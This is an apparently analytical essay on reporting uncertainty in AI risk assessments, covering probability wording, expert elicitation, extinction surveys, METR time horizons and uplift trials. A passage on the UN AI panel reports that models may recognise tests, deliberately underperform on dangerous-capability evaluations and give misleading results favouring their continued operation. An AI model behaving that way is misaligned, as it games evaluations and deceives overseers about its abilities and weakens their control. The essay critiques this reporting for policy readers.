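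A small loss of trust in the number is reasonable if readers had assumed it was exact. Readers who saw the word "estimated", however, did not notice any uncertainty, so a drafter who writes "an estimated 60%" may wrongly believe they have hedged.

The verbal statement in these experiments contained less information than the range, so the comparison was not purely between words and numbers. The figures also described the present or recent past, so the results support printing a margin of error beside a test score more directly than printing a probability beside a forecast.

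Word choice may matter for forecasts too. *How the UN's language around climate change risks is 'eroding' public trust* (2025), a news report, describes a University of Essex survey of more than 4,000 UK residents. Some of the IPCC's terms made respondents think that scientists were "divided" or that their predictions were "extreme or implausible".

### High confidence in vague statements

Adding a numerical probability to a vague claim does not make the claim definite. The InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, reviewed the IPCC in *Climate change assessments* (2010). The UN and the IPCC requested the review after criticism of the IPCC's 2007 report, which included a false date for the disappearance of Himalayan glaciers.

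The reviewers found that the 2007 impacts summary attached confidence levels to statements too vague to refute. It said with "very high confidence" that nearly all European regions would be "negatively affected by some future impacts of climate change". It also listed, with "high confidence", drier summers, heatwave risks and more peatland fires in Central and Eastern Europe, but did not say when these would happen or how much warming would cause them. The reviewers said that such a statement could well have an 80% chance of being true under some set of circumstances.

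The reviewers also criticised a widely quoted sentence that farm yields in some African countries could fall "by up to 50% by 2020". It had been given high confidence on the basis of a few unpublished studies. In a footnote, the reviewers added that "up to" arguably made the sentence certain to be true, because any smaller fall would satisfy it.

At the time, the IPCC defined its confidence levels with numbers. *Advancing the Science of Climate Change*, a report from the US National Academies, gives the old definition of "very high confidence" as at least a nine in ten chance of being correct. Authors were assigning probabilities to statements that no observation could prove wrong. The InterAcademy Council recommended giving probabilities only for well-defined outcomes with sufficient evidence, and printing numbers as well as words. In new guidance that November, Mastrandrea and colleagues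 removed the numbers from the confidence scale.

### How British intelligence analysts use "likely"

Intelligence analysts also have to judge one-off events, often from poor information. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out their "probability yardstick". The last column of the table below gives the closest of the IPCC's seven main terms.

| UK term | Approximate probability | IPCC term |
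|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% | Very unlikely |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | Unlikely |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Mostly unlikely |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% | About as likely as not |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% | About as likely as not, or likely above 66% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | Likely |
| Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% | Very likely |

The UK scale has gaps between its terms where the IPCC's terms overlap, so each UK term has an upper limit as well as a lower one. But the same word can mean different things in two documents that an official reads. An event with a 60% chance is "likely" in a UK intelligence assessment and "about as likely as not" in an IPCC climate report.

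Analysts use words rather than exact percentages because they rarely base their judgements on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would look too precise. The yardstick also discourages sentences such as "if X were to occur then Y might happen", which imply a judgement without stating one.

Like the IPCC, the UK government keeps confidence separate from probability. Analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, and explain what limits it and, where appropriate, what would raise it. One criterion is how quickly the situation is changing, which would be useful for AI because careful studies can agree about last year's models and still be a poor guide to this year's.

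### The two AI reports

Neither of the 2026 international AI reports defines a probability scale for words such as "likely" in its opening pages or executive summary, so an official who reads only the summary won't learn how probable "likely" is meant to be.

Bengio and colleagues use "likely", "plausible", "may", "could" and "uncertain" in the executive summary of their report. The UK's AI Security Institute provides the report's secretariat, but a reader cannot tell whether "likely" is used as British intelligence defines it, as the IPCC defines it or in its everyday sense.

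Some of their sentences have the fault that the InterAcademy Council criticised. They write that AI "will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks" without saying by when or how many. They also write that risk management measures "will likely fail to prevent some AI-related incidents", which is close to certain, since the same summary describes harms that have already happened.

Saying that something cannot be ruled out is another common hedge, and it gives no probability. In their list of key developments, Bengio and colleagues write that companies could not rule out that new models might "meaningfully help" novices develop biological weapons. A reader might take that as a 2% chance or a 50% chance. The executive summary replaces "meaningfully help" with "assist", which is easier to satisfy because a textbook could also assist a novice.

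Such words are more informative when they describe the evidence. The executive summary says that "early evidence" shows no effect on overall employment and that economists disagree about the size of future effects. These phrases serve the same purpose as the IPCC's ratings for evidence and agreement. The introduction adds that some risks have "robust empirical evidence", while others rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. The executive summary only contrasts documented harms with risks that "remain more uncertain", so its readers do not learn what kind of evidence supports the uncertain ones.

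Summaries sometimes omit hedges that appear in the body. In the introduction to their first chapter, Bengio and colleagues write that test performance "often seems to overstate" how useful a system is in practice. In the executive summary, they write without a hedge that test performance does not reliably predict usefulness or risk. They also leave out the direction of the error, so an official who reads only the summary would not learn that tests tend to overstate how useful systems are.

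The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI dropped a more important hedge from its executive summary. In its section on measurement, the panel writes that AI models "may understand when they are being tested" and could choose to do worse on tests of dangerous capabilities. In the executive summary, it writes that leading systems already have a growing ability to recognise tests and produce misleading results. That sentence still contains "may", but the word now applies to whether this behaviour will make oversight harder.

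The firmer version of the claim about recognising tests is closer to the evidence, since testers had already seen Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognise tests in 2025. The lost uncertainty matters more for the second claim, that systems produce misleading results "that would favour their continued operation", because an official who reads only the summary will think this is better established than the section on measurement suggests.

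The panel also uses "may" for very different kinds of doubt. It says AI "may have" cut the work of screening research literature by roughly 60% in some settings, which expresses doubt about something that has already happened. It also says the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", without stating how probable that is.

Readers also cannot tell which of the panel's findings are disputed. The panel is mandated to document both consensus and disagreement, but it states only that members broadly agree with the report and need not endorse every point. The IPCC rates agreement on individual findings, which is far more useful to someone who has to act on one of them.

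The UN panel has a particular reason to print numbers because it publishes its executive summary in six languages. In the multi-country study, Budescu found that adding numerical ranges made people's interpretations more similar across languages.

### Does a probability scale suit AI?

A probability scale can't be ruled out for AI just because there is no long record from which to calculate frequencies, such as how often AI systems escape human control. British intelligence analysts manage without such records, and the IPCC does not rely on frequencies alone. Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, points out that IPCC authors calculate likelihoods with both frequentist statistics, which treat probability as a long-run frequency, and Bayesian statistics, which treat it as a degree of belief. However, writers should tell readers when a number is someone's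 judgement.

Many AI findings are too vague, or rest on too few studies, for any probability to mean much. When a process is poorly understood, the IPCC's guidance is to report the evidence and agreement without assigning even a confidence level. "Limited evidence, low agreement" would suit many claims about loss of control, and a minister would learn more from it than from "may".

A summary can report test results without the word "likely". If a model succeeds in six of ten attempts, the summary can give that count, the test conditions and a margin of error, which is wide for so few attempts.

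A probability scale works best for forecasts with a definite outcome and a date, such as whether an AI system will pass a named test by the end of 2028. Writers should print the probability range beside a word such as "likely", say how they obtained the range from experts or models, and rate their confidence separately.

For rare catastrophes, the number matters more than the word. When given no number, half of the 2009 volunteers read "very unlikely" as a chance of about one in three or more. Even the IPCC's lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers any chance from zero to 1%. A government might spend heavily to prevent a disaster with a 1% chance and very little on one with a one-in-a-million chance, so it needs to know which one the scientists mean.

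## How should expert judgement about AI risk be reported?

Nobody can work out the chance of an AI catastrophe by counting past ones, so the figures that reach ministers come from asking people. Some figures come from months of organised questioning and others from a remark in an interview, but the two kinds can look identical in a summary.

### How to ask experts

Expert elicitation is a structured way of asking specialists for probabilities or estimates where data are missing. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* sets out a seven-step procedure based on several earlier protocols and calls elicitation one of the few options when policy cannot wait for conclusive evidence.

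The organiser first chooses the experts, which is hard for AI risk because a machine-learning researcher may know little about biological weapons, power grids or how governments behave in a crisis. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* recommends choosing people who know the subject over people trained in probability, and asking them about things they could observe directly.

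The organiser then defines a question whose answer everyone can check later, such as "Will a cyberattack carried out by AI cut power to a million people for a day before 2030?" Each expert would interpret "Will AI cause a catastrophe?" differently. Experts also need a way to decline to answer. *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks* reports that experts assessing two flame retardants wanted a box for "I don't know". The form offered only "very low confidence", which they considered a very different answer.

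For an uncertain quantity, the organiser usually asks for a range as well as a best guess. A common format is three numbers that the expert thinks the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. Experts often answer alone, then discuss their reasons and revise. Discussion can leave experts more in agreement but less certain. *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts in understanding risks* reports this result from a study of risks to New Zealand bays. A drafter who mistook the experts' agreement for confidence would misreport it.

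Finally, the organiser may score the experts on questions with known answers and combine their estimates. The health-care researchers found that almost every choice of method lacked empirical support, so a summary should at least name the method used to produce its number.

### Weighting experts by their record

Roger Cooke's "Classical Model" gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) describe it as a key aid to decision-making during the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat, which began in 1995.

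Each expert answers questions in their own field whose answers the organiser knows or will soon know. The organiser then calculates two scores.

Calibration measures whether the true values fall where the expert's ranges imply. If a perfectly calibrated expert answers 20 questions, about one true value should fall below the 5% mark, nine between the 5% and 50% marks, nine between the 50% and 95% marks, and one above the 95% mark. The organiser calculates 2N × Σ s ln(s/p), where N is the number of questions, s is the share of true values that fell in each interval and p is the expected share. The organiser then uses a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom to find the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a result at least this large by chance. This probability is the calibration score.

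Information measures how narrow the expert's ranges are, compared with a flat spread over all plausible values. The expert's weight is calibration multiplied by information, or zero if calibration falls below a cutoff. The table shows three invented experts.

| Expert | True values in the four intervals | Calibration | Information | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
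| B | 3, 7, 7, 3 | 0.10 | 1.5 | 0.15 |
| C | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.0001 | 2.5 | 0.0003 |

With a cutoff of 0.05, expert A gets about three quarters of the weight, B gets the rest and C gets none. C gave the narrowest ranges and would probably sound the most authoritative to a minister, but half the true values fell outside C's ranges.

Cooke and a co-author tested a method that weights experts by their performance on test questions, using data from 33 professional studies carried out after 2006. They set the weights using some of the questions and checked the combined forecast on the others. The weighted forecast usually beat a simple average, though Cooke invented the method.

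The method is harder to use for AI catastrophes, because no expert has a record of predicting them. Organisers could use questions about near-term progress instead. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares one set of forecasts with what happened. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs surveys and forecasting tournaments, asked experts how long a software task AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median expert forecast of 3.4 hours. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, less than three weeks later, METR, the organisation that runs the benchmark, added a model that reached 3.1 hours, close to the median forecast for the end of the year.

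Questions like this can show who forecasts benchmarks well. Whether the same people are good at judging the chance of human extinction is unknown.

### When not to ask

Expert elicitation can also be the wrong method. *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (Morgan, 2014) distinguishes topics on which some people know enough to make informed predictions from topics on which nobody does. Someone can understand neural networks thoroughly and still have no basis for predicting what a far more capable system would do in 2060.

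Morgan also warns that elicitation is not a cheap or easy alternative to research. Governments should use it only when even the best available research will leave them knowing too little to decide in time. If a ministry wants to know whether a filter stops dangerous requests, it should pay for a test instead of polling specialists. In slides that draw on the paper, Morgan defines elicitation as seeking "carefully reasoned judgments", which rules out quick estimates entered in an online form.

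Expert forecasts can help governments interpret test results. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot with eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. They predicted how much AI progress would speed up, and how society would change, if AI systems achieved certain hypothetical results on tests of AI research. Eighteen people are too few for the forecasts to be conclusive, but ministers need to know what a test result would imply.

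Some expert knowledge may not be expressible as a probability. *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists' uncertainty about climate change?* points out that standard elicitation methods assume it is, although work in decision theory has shown that it need not be. An expert might rule out anything below 1% or above 30% but have no reason to prefer one figure in between over another. If the form accepts only a single number and the expert writes 10%, the summary will report more precision than the expert had.

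### Nine experts and one event

Suppose nine experts give these probabilities for the same event by the same date: 0.1, 0.5, 1, 1, 2, 10, 20, 40 and 50%. The median, or middle answer, is 2%, and the mean is about 14%. Some forecasters prefer to convert the probabilities to odds and take their geometric mean, which is 3.7% when converted back to a probability.

A drafter could defend reporting the panel's estimate as either 2% or 14%, and a minister would probably react differently to each. Neither figure shows that the panel is split. Four experts say 1% or less, one is in between, and four say 10% or more, though none gave an answer close to 14%.

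Both figures also depend heavily on which experts took part. Without the expert who said 2%, the median would be 5.5%, and without the one who said 50%, the mean would fall to about 9%. The mean also barely reflects disagreement among the low estimates. If the lowest had been one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the mean would still be about 14%.

A government should use the mean, 14%, if it thinks each expert is equally likely to be right and wants to multiply the probability of the harm by its size. The minister should know that the mean reflects a choice to treat the experts as equally reliable.

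The summary could report the panel in one sentence:

> Nine experts estimated the chance of this event by 2035. Four said 1% or less, one said 2%, and four said 10% or more. Their answers ranged from 0.1% to 50%.

A second sentence should explain why experts disagree, because the reason can matter more than the numbers. The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio et al., 2024) states that views on risk often differ because experts have different expectations about what society will do to limit it. Some low estimates may therefore assume that governments will act. If a minister is reassured by such an estimate and does nothing, that assumption no longer holds.

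### What surveys about AI extinction have found

The best-known survey shows a similar gap between median and mean. In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts emailed a questionnaire to 18,459 working addresses of researchers who had published at leading AI venues, and received 2,778 responses (15%). One question asked for the probability that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered this question, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

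AI Impacts gave other respondents different wordings. One version added "within the next 100 years", and the mean was 14.4%. Another asked for the probability that human inability to control future advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and the median doubled from 5% to 10%. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than all of them combined. AI Impacts says in its *FAQ* that it asks similar questions in several ways to detect such sensitivity to wording, and that it highlights this sensitivity in its reports. A summary that quotes only "5%" leaves it out.

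The format of the answer can affect estimates even more. In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, people who gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median of 5%. People who gave it as "1 in X", after seeing examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, had a median of 1 in 15 million. The first figure is 750,000 times the second.

Critics also question who responds to these surveys and how carefully they answer. One researcher who ignored the AI Impacts invitation suggested in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that such surveys may attract junior people and those keen to be heard. This is speculation, but a 15% response rate makes such a bias possible. Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, doubted that most respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis".

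In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to try to make people think harder. About half of the 169 forecasters were superforecasters and half were experts. Hadshar, writing with the institute, says the tournament had four stages over four months, with incentives for accurate predictions and persuasive reasons. The groups still disagreed after this careful argument. The median chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI specialists.

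The table sets these results beside two newer ones.

| Who answered | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | 5% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI specialists, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Audience before a Harvard event on AI risk | Extinction or similar disempowerment, with "unimpeded" added to the question | 50% |
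| 241 language models, 2026 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | 10% |

The Harvard audience chose to attend an event on the subject, and the organisers accept that this probably explains part of the difference. The last row comes from *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026). The middle 90% of the models' estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower spread than among human experts. This agreement is weak evidence about the risk, because the models learned from overlapping text and may be repeating the same human guesses. A summary that reported "241 systems agree" would wrongly imply that the estimates were independent.

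An open-ended question about what worries researchers most does not measure how likely they think extinction is, so the answers need not contradict these figures. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries "What worries you most about AI?" The centre answers its title by saying that the survey "suggests not". But the question measures what comes to mind first, and a researcher could put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about disinformation.

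Estimates also go out of date. In 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, surveyed national security experts about AI catastrophe. In IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, lead author Mariami Tkeshelashvili says that recent loss-of-control incidents involving frontier models all happened after the survey closed and would probably have changed the answers. A summary should give the month when the experts answered, which may be long before publication.

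### How summaries change forecasts

Even the people who run a survey can distort its results when they summarise them. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduces LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly survey. It compares experts, including computer scientists and economists, with superforecasters and the public.

In its first round, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, then asked what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each as the best description. Experts' average answer for "rapid" was 23%, which the institute initially reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But someone who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" expects most of the panel to choose something else, and has not stated a probability that progress will be rapid. After critics pointed this out, the institute corrected both its report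 and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

In a later case, the institute left out a condition. It wrote in a February 2026 blog post that superforecasters were the "most bullish" group about automated forecasting. Their median forecast had AI beating the human score on a benchmark called ForecastBench by 2028, compared with 2030 for experts. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) compares the post with the full report, in which some forecasters warned that the benchmark favours AI because it has many data-heavy questions, a fixed human baseline from 2024 and repeated attempts by AI systems. In the post, the institute said only that the significance of the milestone was "debated". Good Judgment sells forecasts by human superforecasters, so it has an interest in the matter, but the passage it quotes would have changed many readers' conclusions.

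An average can hide movement in both directions, as in the institute's newest results. Its post on the spring 2026 survey has a heading stating that experts and superforecasters have "updated their expectations of AI's impact upward". Among those who took part in both 2025 and 2026, the experts' mean forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-level scale of a technology's importance. But 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, and 11% lowered theirs by more than one. The heading is true of the averages, and the post gives these figures further down, but someone who read only the heading might think the whole panel had raised its forecasts.

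A range can mislead in a similar way. In the same survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that outperforms most professionals at non-physical work) exists. Assuming that happens, experts gave a median date of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. This range shows how uncertain a typical expert is but not how much the experts disagree, and a summary should report both.

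### Consensus, extremes and dissent

A panel that has to agree on a text may leave out its members' most alarming estimates if it keeps only what nobody disputes. Anthony Patt argued in 1999 that large scientific assessments tend to neglect unlikely but extreme outcomes. Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues made a similar case in *The Limits of Consensus* (*Science*, 2007), with sea level as an example. The IPCC's 2007 summary projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. That range excluded future rapid changes in the flow of ice sheets, which scientists did not understand well enough to quantify. The IPCC stated the exclusion and warned that larger rises were possible, but "59 centimetres" is easier to quote than the warning.

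The flame-retardant study, though from another field, supports the argument. It notes that expert opinions are often more diverse in an elicitation than in consensus documents, and that elicitation records a view even if only one or two people hold it.

The opposing worry is that unfiltered individual estimates mislead. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists well-known people's estimates of the probability of AI "doom", from 10–20% for Geoffrey Hinton to 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy. It warns that many such estimates have no date, and that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or some other catastrophe. The people listed answered different questions, so their estimates cannot be compared like responses to a poll.

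News coverage can leave out even more. The headline of CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) gave the estimate of one person, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter that month reported that this was a personal estimate for the next decade, and that Hubinger judged current models to be low-risk. An official who saw only the headline would miss the timescale and his judgement of current models.

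Patt and Oppenheimer's concern seems the more serious one for an official summary, because drafters cannot recover an estimate that a panel has negotiated away. They can fix the problems with individual estimates by asking everyone the same question with a specified date and printing the full range of answers. The 2022 tournament also suggests that disagreement about AI is not just the result of carelessness, since it persisted through months of structured argument. That persistence was the tournament's most useful result, and a single agreed figure would have hidden it.

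Panels also need a way to report dissent from findings that are not expressed as numbers. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says in general terms that its 40 members broadly agree, but a reader cannot tell from this whether one member or fifteen doubted a particular finding, or whether they thought it too alarming or too mild.

The 2024 interim report was more open about disagreement. Bengio and colleagues wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". In the executive summary, they reported that some experts thought a slowdown in progress was by far the most likely outcome, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or likely. An official reading the summary cannot tell how many experts held each view. The report also has a section called "Differing views", but it comes on page 86, after the conclusion.

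Named minority statements let readers judge a dissenter's expertise and interests. But a scientist may face pressure in their home country for signing an objection, and giving one dissenter a full page can make experts look evenly divided. Putting dissent in footnotes avoids exaggerating it, but busy readers skip footnotes.

In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, written before the UN created its AI panel, Bommasani (2025) argues that AI has bodies that gather evidence but none that establishes what scientists agree on. Bommasani wants NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, to do this. One model is the IPCC, whose reports can describe alternative interpretations where authors disagree.

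In a short summary, it would probably work best to count the members who hold each view and give their reasons. An invented example would be: "Of 40 members, 33 support this finding, five think it overstates the danger because the tests were artificial, and two think it understates the danger because the models may have recognised the tests." The panel could list in an annex the names of members who agree to it. It would need to report counts only for the few findings that a government is most likely to act on, and it could start with its next annual report, which will inform a second global dialogue in New York in May 2027.

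## What must survive when an AI test result is reduced to one sentence?

A test result means little unless the reader knows how the test was run. METR's time horizon, one of the most widely quoted measurements in AI, is an example. It is the length of task that an AI system completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length means how long the task takes a skilled human. Each part of that definition affects what a minister should conclude from the number, and most news reports leave out at least one.

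### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR first finds out how long its tasks take people. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average, to complete tasks in those fields as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is less distorted by one very slow attempt than an ordinary average. If nobody has completed a task, a researcher usually estimates how long it would take.

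An AI agent then attempts each task several times, and METR marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. The version of the test METR used in early 2026 had about 230 tasks, which took people from one second to more than 20 hours.

METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

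Here p(t) is the predicted chance that the agent completes a task that takes a human time t. The time horizon is h, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and p(t) is one half. METR chooses the h and β that best fit the agent's passes and failures, and gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks.

Suppose an agent has a time horizon of 4 hours and β is 0.7. For the agent to succeed 80% of the time, β(log₂ h − log₂ t) must equal the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. Dividing by 0.7 gives 1.98, so the task must be 2^1.98 (about 3.9) times shorter than 4 hours, or about one hour long. The same formula gives the other rows of this table.

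| Time the task takes a human | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 2.5 minutes | 99% |
| 15 minutes | 94% |
| 1 hour | 80% |
| 2 hours | 67% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 33% |
| 16 hours | 20% |

A minister who hears that this agent "can do four-hour tasks" might give it work that it will fail half the time. The drop in the table is typical. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found that 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

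A 50% success rate is also an average across tasks, and the agent's chance of success on any one task can be far from even. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. An official who wants an agent for a particular job will learn more by trying it on that job than from the average.

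A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI system can complete, by how long they take people. Readers often mistake it for how long the system can work on its own, but agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can do. METR's professionals also come to each task without any background, like a new employee or a freelancer, so a ministry's own staff who already knew the project would probably finish sooner.

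### How far to trust the number

The estimates are least certain for the most capable models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the figure literally. The test has few very long tasks, METR often had to guess how long people would need for them, and the best models already pass most of the test.

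Reasonable changes to the analysis also change the estimate. In a post on its modelling choices, METR (2026) reports that Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 12 hours to just over 7 if the calculation leaves out publicly available tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on those tasks, and METR suspects the drop shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the estimate.

Opus 4.6's 50% horizon would have been shorter if the model had done better on easy tasks. When METR recalculated the results as if the model had passed every task under 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell to 9 hours, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours. The real model had failed a few very easy tasks, and the logistic curve can fit those failures only by sloping more gently, which lengthens the 50% horizon. A summary that gives both horizons is therefore harder to misread than one that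 gives only the larger number.

In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. In November it published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

METR's update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. In one task, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

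*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra have a time horizon of about a working week, and that this horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. It attributes both figures to The Information. The headline mentions that AI "still fails the judgment test" but gives no success rate. If the week is a 50% horizon, like METR's best-known figures, a model would fail about half of the tasks of that length.

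The growth rate is more reliable than the horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. If every human time were double its true value, every model's horizon would be doubled too, but the growth rate would stay the same. The trend could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, which the reanalysis could not check.

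Difficulty for AI also does not rise in proportion to task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared the two using results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes, but above 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

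All of these figures come from tidy, clearly specified tasks, most of which a computer can mark. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and score substantially lower when their work is judged as a whole. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap between performance on tidy tests and real work is enormous. Naam compared horizons estimated from a general index of AI capability with data from OpenAI and Google on work inside those companies. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are uncertain because they depend on converting one measure into another, but METR's results also show a gap.

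### How the finding reached the news

In July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI included the trend in its executive summary. The summary does not name a source, but the description fits METR's work. Olivia Le Poidevin then reported the claim for Reuters on 1 July, and Shein (2026) reported it for the trade publication eWeek in *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause 'Catastrophic Harm'*.

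| Text | What doubles every four to seven months | Conditions missing |
|---|---|---|
| UN panel | "the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can accomplish" | Success rate, human timing |
| Le Poidevin | AI's "task complexity" | Success rate, human timing, software, "one study", length |
| Shein | "the length of tasks they can handle" | Success rate, human timing, software, "one study" |

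The panel's omissions did the most damage, because journalists could not copy a success rate the summary left out. A careful reader might guess that "length" refers to human time, since the panel's next sentence mentions tasks that take human programmers days or weeks. But nothing nearby suggests that systems fail half the tasks at the quoted length.

Le Poidevin described METR's measure of task length as a measure of "complexity". The word is natural for a general reader, but METR has no scale of complexity, and Fithian's results show that a task twice as long need not be twice as hard. Le Poidevin also attributed the finding to the panel's report, which made one study's result look like the conclusion of 40 experts.

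Shein kept the word "length" but applied the trend to everything AI agents do, and added that the trend could eventually make AI useful for administrative work and scientific discovery. METR has found similar growth in other fields, but with very different horizons, so an official could not use the software trend to predict when an agent will be able to handle benefit claims. Either journalist could have prevented this misreading by keeping the word "software".

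All three texts give a doubling time of four to seven months, but few readers will realise how wide that range is. Doubling every seven months means growing about 3.3-fold in a year, while doubling every four months means growing 8-fold. After two years, the totals are about 11-fold and 64-fold. An agent with a 4-hour horizon would reach a 40-hour working week after 23 months at the slower rate and 13 months at the faster one. A government planning a law needs to know which rate to expect, so a summary should print the yearly growth beside the doubling time.

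The two ends of the panel's range probably describe a long-term trend and a recent one, rather than a margin of error. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* gives a doubling time of about seven months for the whole period from 2019 to 2025, and Cotra wrote in early 2026 that it was unclear whether growth had recently sped up. If so, a reader should not assume that the truth lies in the middle of the range. News reports by Newsroom America and Faisal have since confused the two trends, writing that METR's original chart showed a doubling about every four months.

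### What "no significant difference" means

A summary can also mislead by reporting that a test found nothing. This matters most for studies of "uplift", which measure how much better people do at a task with AI than without it. Researchers usually assign participants at random to use the internet with or without an AI model, then compare the groups.

A difference is usually called statistically significant if a gap at least that large would appear by chance less than 5% of the time when the AI has no effect. A difference that is not significant could be due to chance or to a real effect that the study was too small to detect.

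In an early example, published in January 2024, OpenAI asked 50 biology experts and 50 students to answer questions about biological threats. Half of each group had access to GPT-4, its leading model at the time. On a ten-point accuracy scale, experts with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. Neither difference was statistically significant. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift".

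The words "at most" were the problem, because 0.88 points was the study's best estimate of the effect, not its upper limit. With about 25 people in each group, the true effect could have been considerably larger, or zero. "We found a mild uplift that may be due to chance" would have been accurate without adding length.

Between June and August 2025, the research organisation Active Site ran a larger trial that randomly assigned 153 novices to carry out laboratory tasks with or without AI models. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the main series of tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

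A standard calculation from those counts gives a 95% interval for the effect of AI that runs from about 10 percentage points fewer completions to about 7 points more. Only 6.6% of the internet group succeeded, so 7 more points would double the rate. The summary "AI does not help novices in the laboratory" would therefore go too far, because the result is compatible with a large benefit. A trial would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10%.

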